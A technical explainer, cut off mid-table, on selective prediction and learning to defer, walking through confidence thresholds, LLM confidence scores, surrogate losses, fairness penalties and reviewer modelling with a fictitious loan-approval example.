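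Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, derives a version that does cover selective error. For a target α and n held-out cases, the selective error is at most

α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1).

K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one case is left out, and E[K] is its average. With a 10% target, 999 cases and an average K of 5, the limit is 10.9%. K tends to be small when confidence ranks the cases well.

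Like any target for selective error, these guarantees are about averages, not individual applicants.

### When the cases change after launch

The guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability, which means that any order of the held-out and new cases is equally likely.

A change in the mix of cases can raise the selective error, even if the model stays equally accurate within each band. At a threshold of 75%, the fictitious lender's calibrated model decides 500 easy and 300 middling applications, with a selective error of 10.6%. Suppose that after launch the lender receives 200 easy, 600 middling and 200 hard applications. The model still decides 800 of them, but it now makes 10 + 120 = 130 errors, a selective error of 16.3%.

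Zhou and Wang tested what happens when whole groups of cases are new. They simulated six groups with different error rates, set the threshold on three and tested it on the other three. With a 10% target, the exact bound should have failed in at most 10% of trials, but it failed in 27%. It never failed when both halves contained all six groups. They also tested a detector of AI-generated images on image generators that were missing from the held-out data. With a 20% target, the threshold failed in every trial where all three of the hardest generators were new, and in no trial where at most one of them was new.

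Setting a threshold for each known group and using the strictest one cut the failures in the simulation from 27% to 1%. It also cut coverage from 62% to 2%, so the system deferred nearly everything.

If the mix of applications is all that has changed, the lender can reweight its old cases to match the new mix. In the example above, easy applications are now 0.4 times as common and middling ones twice as common. Weighting the 25 errors on easy applications by 0.4 and the 60 on middling ones by 2 gives the correct figure of 130 errors on 800 applications, and the lender doesn't have to wait for new outcomes. With real data the lender has to estimate the weights, and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require more held-out cases. Reweighting can't correct for types of applicant missing from the old data.

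Reweighting also fails if the same kind of applicant starts to behave differently. In a recession, for example, middling applicants may default more often than before. A lender can detect this only from new outcomes, so it has to keep monitoring them after launch.

### Language models as classifiers

A large language model (LLM) can classify a case described in a prompt. To get a confidence score, one can read the token probability, which is the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, ask the model how sure it is, or run the same prompt several times and count how often the answers agree. The choice of method matters because, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, and vice versa.

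Merdjanovska and colleagues compared them on four tasks. Two involved judging the sentiment of film reviews, one matching products to searches, and one sorting questions by topic. The table gives ECE in percentage points, where lower is better, and AUROC, where higher is better.

| Confidence score | Qwen3-32B: ECE | Qwen3-32B: AUROC | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: ECE | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
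| Token probability | 28.3 | 0.62 | not available | not available |
| Stated confidence | 23.5 | 0.66 | 18.4 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence in each of two best guesses | 20.2 | 0.69 | 13.1 | 0.71 |
| Agreement among four samples | 29.6 | 0.57 | 26.6 | 0.58 |
| Random numbers | 22.3 | 0.48 | 22.5 | 0.49 |

None of these scores separates right from wrong as well as the fictitious lender's three bands do. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, and results depend heavily on the task. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families 100 trivia questions and found AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 for stated confidence. Both are far higher than anything in the table, but they are based on only 17 wrong answers.

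Sample agreement was the weaker signal in both comparisons. In the trivia test, its AUROC was 0.77 and 0.79. For 6 of the 17 wrong answers, every extra sample repeated the mistake. A lender that deferred only when the samples disagreed would never send such a case to a reviewer.

The evidence on token probability is less clear because the results depend on how researchers measure it. Kim and Kang tested five small open models on four sets of questions. The ECE was 43 points for stated confidence and about 31 for token probability. But stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, while token probability had 0.57 when read after the bare question and 0.76 when read after the full prompt that had produced the answer. These were question-answering tests, so the figures may not apply to loan decisions, but a lender should at least measure confidence with the exact prompt it will use.

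Training can improve the scores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models answered each question several times, and the confidence score was the average confidence stated in the answers that agreed with the majority. Retraining cut the score's ECE from 17.6 to 9.7 points on questions like those used in the retraining, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on other kinds of questions. The remaining error was almost twice as large on those other kinds.

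A model's stated confidence may be too coarse for setting a threshold, even if it ranks cases well. On one set of film reviews, Qwen3-32B gave only eight different values, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. Merdjanovska and colleagues could get 97.9% accuracy by deferring 23.6% of the reviews, but to reach 98% they had to defer 39.7%, because there was no threshold in between. Sun and colleagues found the same problem across nine LLMs and three yes/no tasks. The typical model gave six usable levels of confidence, and 58% of cases shared the most common one. When Sun and colleagues asked for three decimal places, the models ranked the cases worse in all six tests.

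Token probabilities can fill the gaps. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the probability of every digit the model might have written in its stated confidence to calculate an average score. They then needed to defer only 28.1% of the reviews to reach 98% accuracy. But many companies don't let customers see these probabilities, and Sun and colleagues could get them for only two of their nine models. They also asked ten related questions about each case and combined the answers, which gave a median of 228 confidence levels but took ten times as many model calls. This improved the ranking mainly for weak models and sometimes made it worse for strong ones.

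The wording of the prompt also affects which side of the threshold a case falls on. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for confidence in the same answers, keeping its meaning, between 4% and 9% of cases moved across an 80% threshold. A lender that rewords its prompt may therefore send different applicants to its reviewers, even though neither the model nor the applications have changed.

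## Learning to defer: taking the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses into account

So far, the fictitious lender's reviewers have been equally accurate on every kind of application. Suppose instead that their accuracy varies. Half of the 200 hard applications are hard because they include documents the model can't read, such as scanned letters from an employer. The other half come from applicants with thin credit files, who have hardly ever borrowed. The model gets 40% of each half wrong. The reviewers can read the letters, so they get only 10% of those applications wrong. On the thin files they get 50% wrong, which is worse than the model and no better than chance.

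| Applications deferred | Model's errors | Reviewers' errors | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 0 | 0 | 165 |
| All 200 hard ones | 85 | 60 | 20 | 165 |
| 100 with unreadable documents | 125 | 10 | 10 | 145 |
| 100 with thin credit files | 125 | 50 | 10 | 185 |

If the lender defers all 200, it gains 20 units on the unreadable documents and loses 20 on the thin files, so it gains nothing overall. It should defer only the applications with unreadable documents. A confidence threshold can't separate them from the thin files, because the model's confidence is 60% in both halves.

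Learning to defer trains a model to abstain where the particular reviewer is likely to do better, whereas rejection learning applies a fixed penalty to each abstention regardless of who decides next. To use learning to defer, the lender needs past cases that show both what its reviewers decided and how the loans turned out.

### The loss of the whole system

Training a model means adjusting it to make some number, the loss, as small as possible. Madras and colleagues use a loss that covers the final decisions of the whole system:

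L = Σ [ (1 − s) · ℓ(Y, M) + s · ℓ(Y, D) ].

The sum runs over the training cases. Y is the true outcome, M is the model's prediction, D is the reviewer's, and s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it decides. The function ℓ measures how bad a prediction was. Each case adds the model's loss if the model decides it and the reviewer's loss if the model defers.

If ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer, L is the number of wrong final decisions. This number is awkward to minimize by small adjustments, because a slight change in a probability usually leaves it unchanged. Madras and colleagues therefore use the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. A loan officer who puts the chance of repayment at 90% adds 0.11 to the loss if the applicant repays and 2.30 if the applicant defaults.

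Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule for a loss that counts mistakes. The system should defer whenever, given what the model can see of the case, the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If each review adds k to the loss, the reviewer's probability of being right must be higher by at least k.

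For applications with unreadable documents, the reviewers are right 90% of the time, or 80% after subtracting the deferral cost of 0.1. That beats the model's 60%, so the lender should defer. For thin files, the reviewers are right 50% of the time, or 40% after the same subtraction, so the model should decide. This is still Chow's rule, but the cost of deferral now depends on the application. The confidence threshold is 80% for files with unreadable documents and 40% for thin ones. Confidence with two classes is never below 50%, so the lender never defers a thin file.

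### When the reviewer's loss is constant

In rejection learning, a fixed price γ_reject takes the place of the reviewer's loss:

L_reject = Σ [ (1 − s) · ℓ(Y, M) + s · γ_reject ].

Madras and colleagues prove that this is a special case of learning to defer, in which the reviewer has the same loss, a, on every case. For example, a reviewer who is never wrong always has a loss of zero. The proof adds a fixed penalty, γ_defer, to each deferral, so the loss on a deferred case is a + γ_defer. Setting γ_defer = γ_reject − a makes that loss equal to γ_reject. The two methods then have the same total loss for every choice of which cases to defer, so the same model minimizes the loss in both.

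The lender's earlier threshold of 75% rested on this assumption. (People don't have exactly the same loss on every case, because they get some right and some wrong. But the result also holds on average if their expected loss is the same whatever the case looks like.)

A referee who assessed the paper by Madras and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, noticed that the original system loss does not include the penalty γ_defer. Without it, the two methods are equivalent only if the reviewer's constant loss, a, equals γ_reject. The referee still accepted the main point that rejection learning with a given penalty corresponds to deferring to a reviewer with a constant loss.

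Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, object on practical grounds that a fixed penalty for deferring does not reflect whether the person who gets the case knows enough to decide it.

### Two ways to build the system

Madras and colleagues implemented learning to defer in two ways. The simpler one chooses the score thresholds post hoc, meaning after training. The lender trains its model as usual, then tries different pairs of thresholds on past cases that its reviewers also decided. For each pair, it adds the model's losses outside the band to the reviewers' losses inside it, and it keeps the pair with the lowest total.

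This does use information about the reviewers. If they are especially poor at applications with scores near 0.5, for example, the result of the search will reflect that. But it treats all applications with the same score alike, so it accounts only for the reviewers' average performance at each score. The fictitious lender would find that deferring a hard application costs as much, on average, as letting the model decide it, so it would see no reason to defer anything, even though its reviewers are excellent on half of the hard applications.

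In the other implementation, a neural network produces both a prediction and a probability π of deferring, and it calculates π from the whole application instead of from the score alone. In the code that Madras and colleagues released, according to Mozannar and Sontag, the loss on one case is

(1 − π) · ℓ(Y, M) + π · ℓ(Y, D).

Training raises π for cases similar to those where the reviewer's loss was lower than the model's, and lowers it where the reviewer's loss was higher, because these changes reduce the total. A single case can mislead, since a reviewer will sometimes guess right about a file with little information. Over thousands of cases, the adjustments add up to favour whichever of the two does better on that kind of case. To learn this, the network only has to detect that the file contains an employer's letter, without reading it.

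Mozannar and Sontag tested how much this matters on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Their simulated reviewer was always right about patients whose X-rays showed a support device, such as a pacemaker, and right 70% of the time about everyone else. They compared three ways of choosing the cases to defer:

- a threshold on the model's confidence alone
- a comparison of the model's confidence with a separate estimate of the reviewer's accuracy on the case
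- a single network that they trained to predict and defer together.

The single network performed best and the threshold worst at every level of coverage. Depending on the condition being diagnosed, the whole system's best AUROC was 0.016 to 0.043 higher with the single network than with the comparison of confidences. With a reviewer who was equally accurate on all X-rays, the comparison of confidences did no better than the threshold. This agrees with the theorem, because there were no differences in the reviewer's accuracy to learn.

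Training the two parts together can also improve the model's own predictions. If the reviewers will handle the applications with unreadable documents, the model need not learn to predict those and can fit the rest better. This helps most when the model is simple or has little data. In 200 simulated trials with simple linear models, a version of Mozannar and Sontag's method that ignored cases the reviewer got right was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the comparison of confidences.

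Madras and colleagues' network lacks this advantage. Mozannar and Sontag point out that it keeps the deferral part from influencing the predicting part during training, so the predictor learns as if it had to decide every case.

### A penalty for unequal error rates

A reviewer may also be less accurate, or more severe, with some groups of people than with others. To take account of this, Madras and colleagues add a penalty to the system loss. They call it "disparate impact", a term that usually refers to unequal rates of favourable decisions. What they measure is how far the final decisions are from equalized odds:

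DI = ½ · ( |FPR_A − FPR_B| + |FNR_A − FNR_B| ).

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates in groups A and B. The measure is "relaxed" because it uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions. If the system would approve an applicant with probability 0.7 and the applicant would default, that counts as 0.7 of a false positive. The measure therefore changes smoothly as the network changes, so training can reduce it in small steps.

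Training minimizes L + w · DI, where w is a weight that someone has to choose. Suppose the lender can choose between two deferral rules (the figures are again invented). Under the first, L is 145 units, and the gaps are 10 percentage points in false positives and 6 in false negatives, so DI is 0.08. Under the second, L is 150 units and both gaps are 2 points, so DI is 0.02.

| Weight w | Rule costing 145 | Rule costing 150 | Lower total |
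|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 150 | the cheaper rule |
| 50 | 149 | 151 | the cheaper rule |
| 100 | 153 | 152 | the more equal rule |

The choice changes at a weight of about 83, where the lender is just willing to pay 5 units to narrow the average gap by 6 points. Nothing in the method tells the lender what the weight should be. Madras and colleagues tried many weights and plotted the accuracy and the gap that each one gave. Since it is a penalty and not a strict limit, some gap may remain at any weight. (Some later methods equalize the rates by construction.)

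The penalty applies to the final decisions because a system can be unfair even when its reviewer is fair. Mozannar and Sontag showed this with 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. They compared the false positive rate, the share of harmless tweets that get flagged, for tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 points for a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both kinds of tweet. When the system chose which tweets to defer by comparing the classifier's confidence with the reviewer's, the gap was 45 points.

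The gap fell to 15 points when they replaced this reviewer with one who was less accurate on tweets that were not in African-American English. Overall accuracy also fell, from 93.2% to 90.6%. The new reviewer's extra mistakes were on the group that the classifier treated better, so they would have offset some of its bias. A penalty on gaps rewards this as much as it rewards better decisions for the worse-off group. The lender could close a gap in false negatives without making anyone better off, by refusing more good applicants in the favoured group.

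### The experiments on COMPAS and Heritage Health

Madras and colleagues tested their method on two datasets. The first, COMPAS, contains records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and is named after a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The task was to predict who would reoffend, and they defined the groups by race. The second, Heritage Health, contains patients' medical records. The task was to predict the Charlson Index, a measure of how many serious illnesses a person has, and they defined the groups by age.

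No people took part as reviewers. Madras and colleagues trained a second classifier to play the reviewer and gave it information that the model did not have. They did this in three versions:

- The accurate reviewer had the extra information and was trained without regard to fairness. It was wrong 24% of the time on COMPAS, against 29% for the model, and 16% of the time on Heritage Health, against 21%.
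- For the highly biased reviewer, they reversed the sign of the fairness penalty, so that training rewarded unequal error rates.
- For the inconsistent reviewer, they flipped 30% of the labels in one subgroup. A reviewer who is wrong 24% of the time would be wrong about 40% of the time after such flips, far more often than the model.

They then compared learning to defer with rejection learning and with a model that decided every case. They conclude that learning to defer can make the whole system both more accurate and less biased. For the biased and inconsistent reviewers, they make the slightly weaker claim that deferral greatly improves accuracy "and/or" fairness.

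As the deferral rate rose, the accuracy of learning to defer first improved and then declined. The fictitious lender's results follow the same pattern. Its costs fall as it defers the 100 applications with unreadable documents and rise again if it goes on to defer the thin files.

The results for the inconsistent reviewer are the most direct evidence that the method adapts to a reviewer, because they show where the deferrals went. Learning to defer sent this reviewer a smaller share of the cases in the subgroup where the reviewer was unreliable than of the other cases. Rejection learning, which had no information about the reviewer, deferred at similar rates in both groups. On COMPAS, rejection learning even deferred slightly less often where the reviewer was reliable, and the referee who noticed this wondered whether the data explained it.

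Madras and colleagues also report minimum subgroup accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup that fares worst. This measure doesn't improve when a system makes subgroups more equal only by making more mistakes on the better-off ones. For a given minimum subgroup accuracy, learning to defer was more accurate overall than rejection learning.

The same referee asked whether that makes it less fair. Suppose two systems are both 70% accurate in their worst subgroup, while in the other subgroups one is 75% accurate and the other 85%. The more accurate system has the larger gap between subgroups, so it is less fair if fairness means equal error rates. If fairness means the best result for the worst-off group, the two systems are equally fair, and the more accurate one gives the other subgroups better results.

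### How far the results carry over to real reviewers

In the COMPAS experiment, the extra information was whether the defendant had committed a violent offence after release. Anyone who had was a reoffender, so the simulated reviewer knew part of the answer, which no judge could have known when making the decision. In Heritage Health, the extra information was the patient's main type of illness, which a doctor might well know. The COMPAS experiment can still show that the method makes use of a better-informed reviewer, but the reviewer's lead of 5 percentage points is not evidence of how well judges would do.

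COMPAS also has problems as a test of fairness. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), a paper on conflicting fairness criteria, used the dataset only for a technical comparison with earlier work and warned that it has no reliable record of the truth. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, reports advice against using it to demonstrate new methods, because results taken out of context could mislead the debate about criminal justice. The choice of groups in Heritage Health is also odd. One NeurIPS referee asked why age counts as a sensitive attribute there, when older people do have more illnesses.

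The comparison with rejection learning favours the new method, since only learning to defer uses the reviewer's decisions in training, which should improve its results. A lender needs to know whether the improvement is worth the cost of collecting those decisions, and the experiments don't show this. If the reviewers are about equally good at all types of case, a confidence threshold gives nearly the same result without the extra data.

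Mozannar and Sontag had trouble getting the method to work when they adapted it to CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They simulated reviewers who were perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest. Even with a reviewer who was perfect on seven classes, the system almost never deferred. Its accuracy was 90.4%, while a system that compared confidences reached 95.5%.

They traced this to the training data. The network learned its training images so well that its loss on them fell to almost zero, while the reviewer kept making mistakes, so deferring seemed worse than predicting during training. The network did make mistakes on new images, but by then it had learned not to defer. The original experiments had two classes and reviewers who gave probabilities, so this result does not test them. Still, a lender should check how often the trained system defers on new cases. Mozannar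 and Sontag suggest training the predictor and the deferral part on different data, and they and others have since designed new loss functions.

### One fixed reviewer

The method assumes that the reviewer who decides the deferred cases will behave like the one in the training data. But a lender, for example, has several loan officers with different habits, and they come and go. A referee worried that the model would fit one person's quirks, and that few organizations have both the true outcomes and enough decisions from each reviewer. After Madras and colleagues replied, the referee accepted that the method could be practical where reviewers share tendencies or where many people label the same cases.

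Keswani and colleagues' system learns to pick one or more people for each case from a pool of reviewers, according to what each is good at, rather than assuming a single reviewer. If the fictitious lender found a specialist who got only 10% of the thin files wrong, it could defer all 200 hard applications, send each half to the reviewer who is better at it, and cut its cost from 145 units to 125. In tests on offensive-language data, including one test with labels from real crowdworkers, the system was more accurate than the classifier alone.

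Even a single reviewer's accuracy changes over a day. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulate reviewers who warm up and then tire. One starts at 80% accuracy, rises to 95% and then sinks towards 50% as deferred cases accumulate. The lender should send applications with unreadable documents to such a reviewer only while the reviewer gets fewer than 30% of them wrong, so at some point in the day it should stop. The system also can't treat each case separately, because every deferral affects the reviewer's accuracy on later ones. Their method tracks the reviewer's workload and considers it for each new case. It was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage, but they tested it on the same kind of fatigue that it is designed for.

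### Knowing who belongs to which group

Calculating the fairness penalty requires knowing which group each person in the training data belongs to, which a lender may not have recorded. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, say that the approach of Madras and colleagues also requires this information when the system decides new cases. That is true of one variant, which has separate cut-offs for each group, but the trained network needs it for new cases only if group membership is one of its inputs. The medical imaging system that Zhang, Masroor and colleagues built uses group membership in training and to measure the results, but not to make decisions.

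The system can still treat groups differently even if the attribute is left out of its inputs. If the reviewers are unreliable with one group, and the network can partly infer the group from other details such as an address, it may learn to defer that group's applications less often. Whether an application went to a reviewer then gives a clue to the applicant's group. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns of this, using a loan system as its example. Anyone who can see which applications the lender deferred may be able to infer something the applicants never disclosed.

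## Training a deferral model and obtaining data on reviewers

The fictitious lender saves 20 units if it defers only the applications with unreadable documents. To pick such cases automatically, it has to apply Mozannar and Sontag's ideal rule, which is to defer when

P(reviewer is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x),

where x is everything the model can see of the case, and the price of a review, if there is one, is added to the right-hand side. Nobody knows the two probabilities, so the lender has to learn them, or at least learn which is larger, from past cases.

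### Why training does not minimize mistakes directly

Ordinary training, which works by small adjustments, can't directly minimize the number of mistakes that the classifier and the deferral rule together make on past cases. This number is called the 0-1 system loss.

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, proved that the difficulty lies in the problem itself, not just in the training method. They studied linear models, which add up a case's details with fixed weights and compare the total with a cut-off. Even when some linear classifier and linear deferral rule together make no mistakes, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a pair that does noticeably better than tossing a coin, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false.

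Loans can illustrate the proof. Suppose applicants repay only if they pass two linear tests, and the reviewer refuses everybody. A perfect system uses the first test as its classifier and defers everyone who fails the second. Finding this system requires working out both tests from a list of who repaid, which computer scientists already knew was hard. Without deferral, there would be only one test to find, and standard methods do that quickly.

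Mozannar and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program to solve problems of moderate size exactly. The program has two yes-or-no variables for each past case (whether the system defers it and whether the classifier gets it wrong), and it can include added constraints, such as a cap on deferrals or equal error rates between groups.

Larger problems need a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the number of mistakes so that training can reduce it in small steps. A surrogate is consistent if the system that minimizes it also follows the ideal rule. This definition assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any rule, so a consistent surrogate can still give poor results with a simple model or a few thousand cases.

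### Comparing two separately trained models

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argued that automation involves deciding which cases to give to the algorithm, and that this depends on estimating both the algorithm's and the human's error for each case. Their method trains one model to predict the outcome and another to predict whether the reviewer will be wrong. The system defers when

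e_model(x) > e_reviewer(x),

where each e is an estimated probability of error. If the estimates are accurate, the fictitious lender's system defers the unreadable documents and keeps the thin files.

The method is consistent, but it doesn't get the benefit of training the classifier and the deferral rule together. Training two networks is also a disadvantage when data are scarce. Mozannar and Sontag compared the method with their single network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. With 2,000 training images and a reviewer who was perfect on five of the ten classes, the two-model system got 62.3% right and the single network 70.1%. With the full training set, the single network's lead averaged about 1 percentage point across reviewers of different skill.

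### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag's network treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For a lender, the network computes three scores, for "repay", "default" and "defer", and a softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. Write p_Y for the output on the true outcome Y, p_defer for the output on deferral, and D for the reviewer's decision. The loss on one case is

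−log p_Y − 1[D = Y] · log p_defer,

where 1[D = Y] is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise. The first term always rewards the network for a high output on the true outcome. The second rewards it for a high output on "defer", but only in cases that the reviewer got right. The system defers when "defer" has the largest output.

If r is the reviewer's probability of being right, the loss is lowest on average when p_defer is r / (1 + r) and the output for each class is that class's probability divided by 1 + r. For the two kinds of hard application, assuming that 60% of each kind repay, this gives:

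| | Unreadable documents | Thin credit files |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's probability of being right | 90% | 50% |
| Output for "repay" | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Output for "default" | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Output for "defer" | 0.47 | 0.33 |

All three outputs have the same divisor, so "defer" ranks highest exactly when the reviewer is more likely to be right than the model's best answer, which makes the surrogate consistent. The loss that Madras and colleagues used is not consistent, at least in Mozannar and Sontag's extension of it to several classes. A more general version of the softmax loss also accounts for the cost of a review, by weighting each option by how far its cost falls below the highest cost.

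Mozannar and Sontag also let the user reduce the weight of the first term on cases that the reviewer gets right, by multiplying it by a factor α. The surrogate is consistent only at α = 1, but the version that did so well in their simulations with simple linear models had α = 0. The versions with α at 0.5 and 1 only matched the comparison of confidences.

### Estimating how often the reviewer is right

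A lender may want to know how likely the reviewer is to be right about a case, as well as where to send it, for example to judge the risk that remains after review. In theory, the lender can calculate this probability, r, from the softmax network's output as p_defer / (1 − p_defer). But the network can output a p_defer above one half, which gives an impossible probability, such as 150% when p_defer is 0.6.

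*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) simulated a reviewer who was right 75% of the time on half of the CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the others. The estimated probability that the reviewer was right exceeded 100% for 39.4% of the test images. With those values lowered to 100%, the expected calibration error was still 7.6 percentage points.

Their remedy is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each answer. Is the outcome "repay"? Is it "default"? Is the reviewer right? With scores g and φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), the loss on one case is

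φ(g_Y) + Σ (over the other classes) φ(−g_i) + φ(±g_defer),

with a plus sign if the reviewer was right and a minus sign if not. The estimate of the reviewer's accuracy is 1 / (1 + e^(−g_defer)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This one-vs-all surrogate is also consistent. It cut the calibration error to 3.0 points, and on photographs of skin lesions its estimates of a simulated reviewer's errors were also much closer to the truth. The system's overall accuracy was about the same as with the softmax or slightly better.

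In exchange, the outputs for the classes no longer add up to 1, so the lender gets a usable probability for the most likely class but not for every class. Verma and Nalisnick also note that one-vs-all methods may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare. Both conditions are common in lending, where defaults are few.

### Simple models that could be perfect together

Mozannar and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which reviewers are perfect on one kind of application and a linear model could handle all the others without a mistake. Every earlier method they tried, including the softmax and one-vs-all surrogates, failed to find a good pair of classifier and deferral rule. The first term of the softmax loss still trains the classifier to answer correctly on cases that only the reviewer needs to get right, and a linear model can't fit all the cases at once.

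Their realizable surrogate is designed for this situation. It is "realizable-consistent": if the permitted models include a pair that makes no mistakes, bringing the surrogate close to its minimum also brings the system error close to zero. This guarantee covers linear models, among others. The same paper reports that the surrogate is also competitive with earlier methods for more complex networks.

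On real data, a pair that makes no mistakes rarely exists, so the guarantee seldom applies as stated. But simple models still matter because data about reviewers are expensive, and a small dataset isn't enough to train a large network. Many organizations also keep a large pretrained network fixed and train only its last layer, which is linear.

### Adding deferral to a finished model

A lender may have bought its model or be unable to afford retraining it. It can then use a post-hoc method, which leaves the classifier alone and learns only when to defer. The most direct one takes past cases and records

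d = 1[model right] − 1[reviewer right].

The value of d is −1 if only the reviewer was right, 1 if only the model was, and 0 otherwise. A second model learns to predict the average of d from the details of the case. That average is −0.3 for applications with unreadable documents and 0.1 for those with thin files. If a review costs a tenth as much as a wrong decision, the lender defers applications with a predicted average below −0.1.

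*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* develops a different method. Imagine two copies of the past cases. In the first copy, each case has the weight w_model = e^(−ℓ(Y, M)/γ), which is large where the model's loss was small. In the second, the weight w_reviewer depends in the same way on the reviewer's loss. A scoring model then learns to tell which copy a case came from. If its output is q, between 0 and 1, and training uses squared error, the loss on one case is

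w_model · (1 − q)² + w_reviewer · q².

A low q means that cases of this kind have more weight in the reviewer's copy, so the system defers when q is below a cut-off. With a loss of 1 for a mistake and γ = 0.5, q is 0.42 for unreadable documents and 0.54 for thin files, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the system defers only the unreadable documents. As γ approaches zero, this cut-off selects the same cases as predicting d and deferring when the prediction is below zero.

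The lender can change the deferral rate without retraining by moving the cut-off. But the consistency guarantee covers only one review price at a time, and when reviews aren't free, it requires different values of γ for the model and the reviewer.

In the experiments, the "expert" was a second neural network, usually a larger one, and the data were small photographs and medical images. On clean data, all the methods, including a plain confidence threshold, performed about equally. When the researchers made the task harder, for instance by adding wrong labels or training the expert mainly on certain classes, the density-ratio losses came first or second. The threshold did very badly on skin images with a specialist expert. Predicting d often worked well too, but it failed in one of the tests with a specialist, perhaps because it tends to overfit. Because the expert was always a network, these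 results don't show how well either method predicts a person's mistakes.

### Two labels for every case

Few past applications have both labels that these methods need, a reviewer's decision and a true outcome. The lender finds out whether someone repays only if it made the loan. If it already defers by confidence, it has reviewers' decisions only on low-confidence applications.

The lender could instead give its reviewers old files whose outcomes it knows, without revealing the outcomes. In medicine, the true label may itself rest on expert opinion. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays, where the true label may be the consensus of three or more radiologists. The reviewer's label should then come from a radiologist outside that group, because a member's label would be compared with a consensus they helped form.

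A deferral model can be trained even when the reviewer has labeled only some of the data. Mozannar and Sontag had 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with only true labels and another 5,000 that also had crowdworkers' answers, which they used to simulate an average person as the reviewer. The softmax loss depends only on whether the reviewer was right, not on which answer was given, so Mozannar and Sontag trained a model on the 5,000 images to predict when the reviewer would be wrong. They used its predictions to fill in the missing reviewer data for the other 50,000, then trained the deferral system on both sets.

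The completed system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for two separately trained models and 95.2% for the simulated person alone. The gain over the person was only about 1 point, but the model decided half of the images itself.

### Several reviewers, including new ones

A lender with many loan officers would need labelled files from each of them. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, reduce this burden by using one model for all reviewers. The model converts a few of a reviewer's past decisions, together with the true answers, into a list of numbers that describes that reviewer's strengths. It then uses this profile and a new image to predict whether the reviewer would be right.

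The predictions fill in the missing reviewer labels, as in the previous method. A deferral network then trains on the completed data with the softmax loss, except that the score for "defer" also depends on the reviewer's profile. The system can handle a new reviewer without retraining by computing a profile from some of their decisions.

Ramgolam and colleagues tested this with ten synthetic reviewers, each perfect on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and always wrong on the other two. They used 100 labelled images per reviewer to fill in the labels, and tested the final system on five of these reviewers and five new ones. The system was about 89% accurate, compared with 76% for the deliberately small classifier, 82% for the reviewers alone and 86% for a system that treated all reviewers alike.

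When the reviewers were perfect on only two classes, however, every version did worse than the classifier alone, by 1 to 12 points. The ideal rule can never do worse than the classifier, since it would stop deferring. The method also depends on consistent reviewers. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that a few erratic answers among the first labels can do disproportionate damage. None of their synthetic reviewers had erratic skills, so a loan officer who gets thin files right half of the time is a harder case than the ones they simulated.

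In the first week, the lender could have each new loan officer decide a set of old files with known outcomes. The tests used 50 decisions per reviewer for the profile.

### Reviewers whose skill changes over time

A profile goes out of date if the reviewer's skill changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. The fatigue-aware method in the previous section assumes a particular relation between workload and accuracy, whereas Mou and colleagues learn the pattern from data.

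In their setting, cases arrive in a sequence, and the reviewer's probability of being right depends on the position t in that sequence as well as on the case. The task itself stays the same, so the classifier doesn't need to change. Only the left-hand side of the ideal rule does. They tried two versions of the softmax surrogate:

- One has a separate "defer" score for each position in the sequence. It can learn that the reviewer is usually worse at the fortieth case than at the tenth, but it can't react to an unusual day.
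- The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier cases forward. At each step it also receives the result of the reviewer's most recent checked answer. In use, it gets such results only for cases it has deferred.

The main test used simulated reviewers whose accuracy over 50 images followed the curves of three real crowdworkers who had labelled CIFAR-10 images. The table gives system accuracy.

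| Method | First worker | Second worker | Third worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax surrogate | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate score for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
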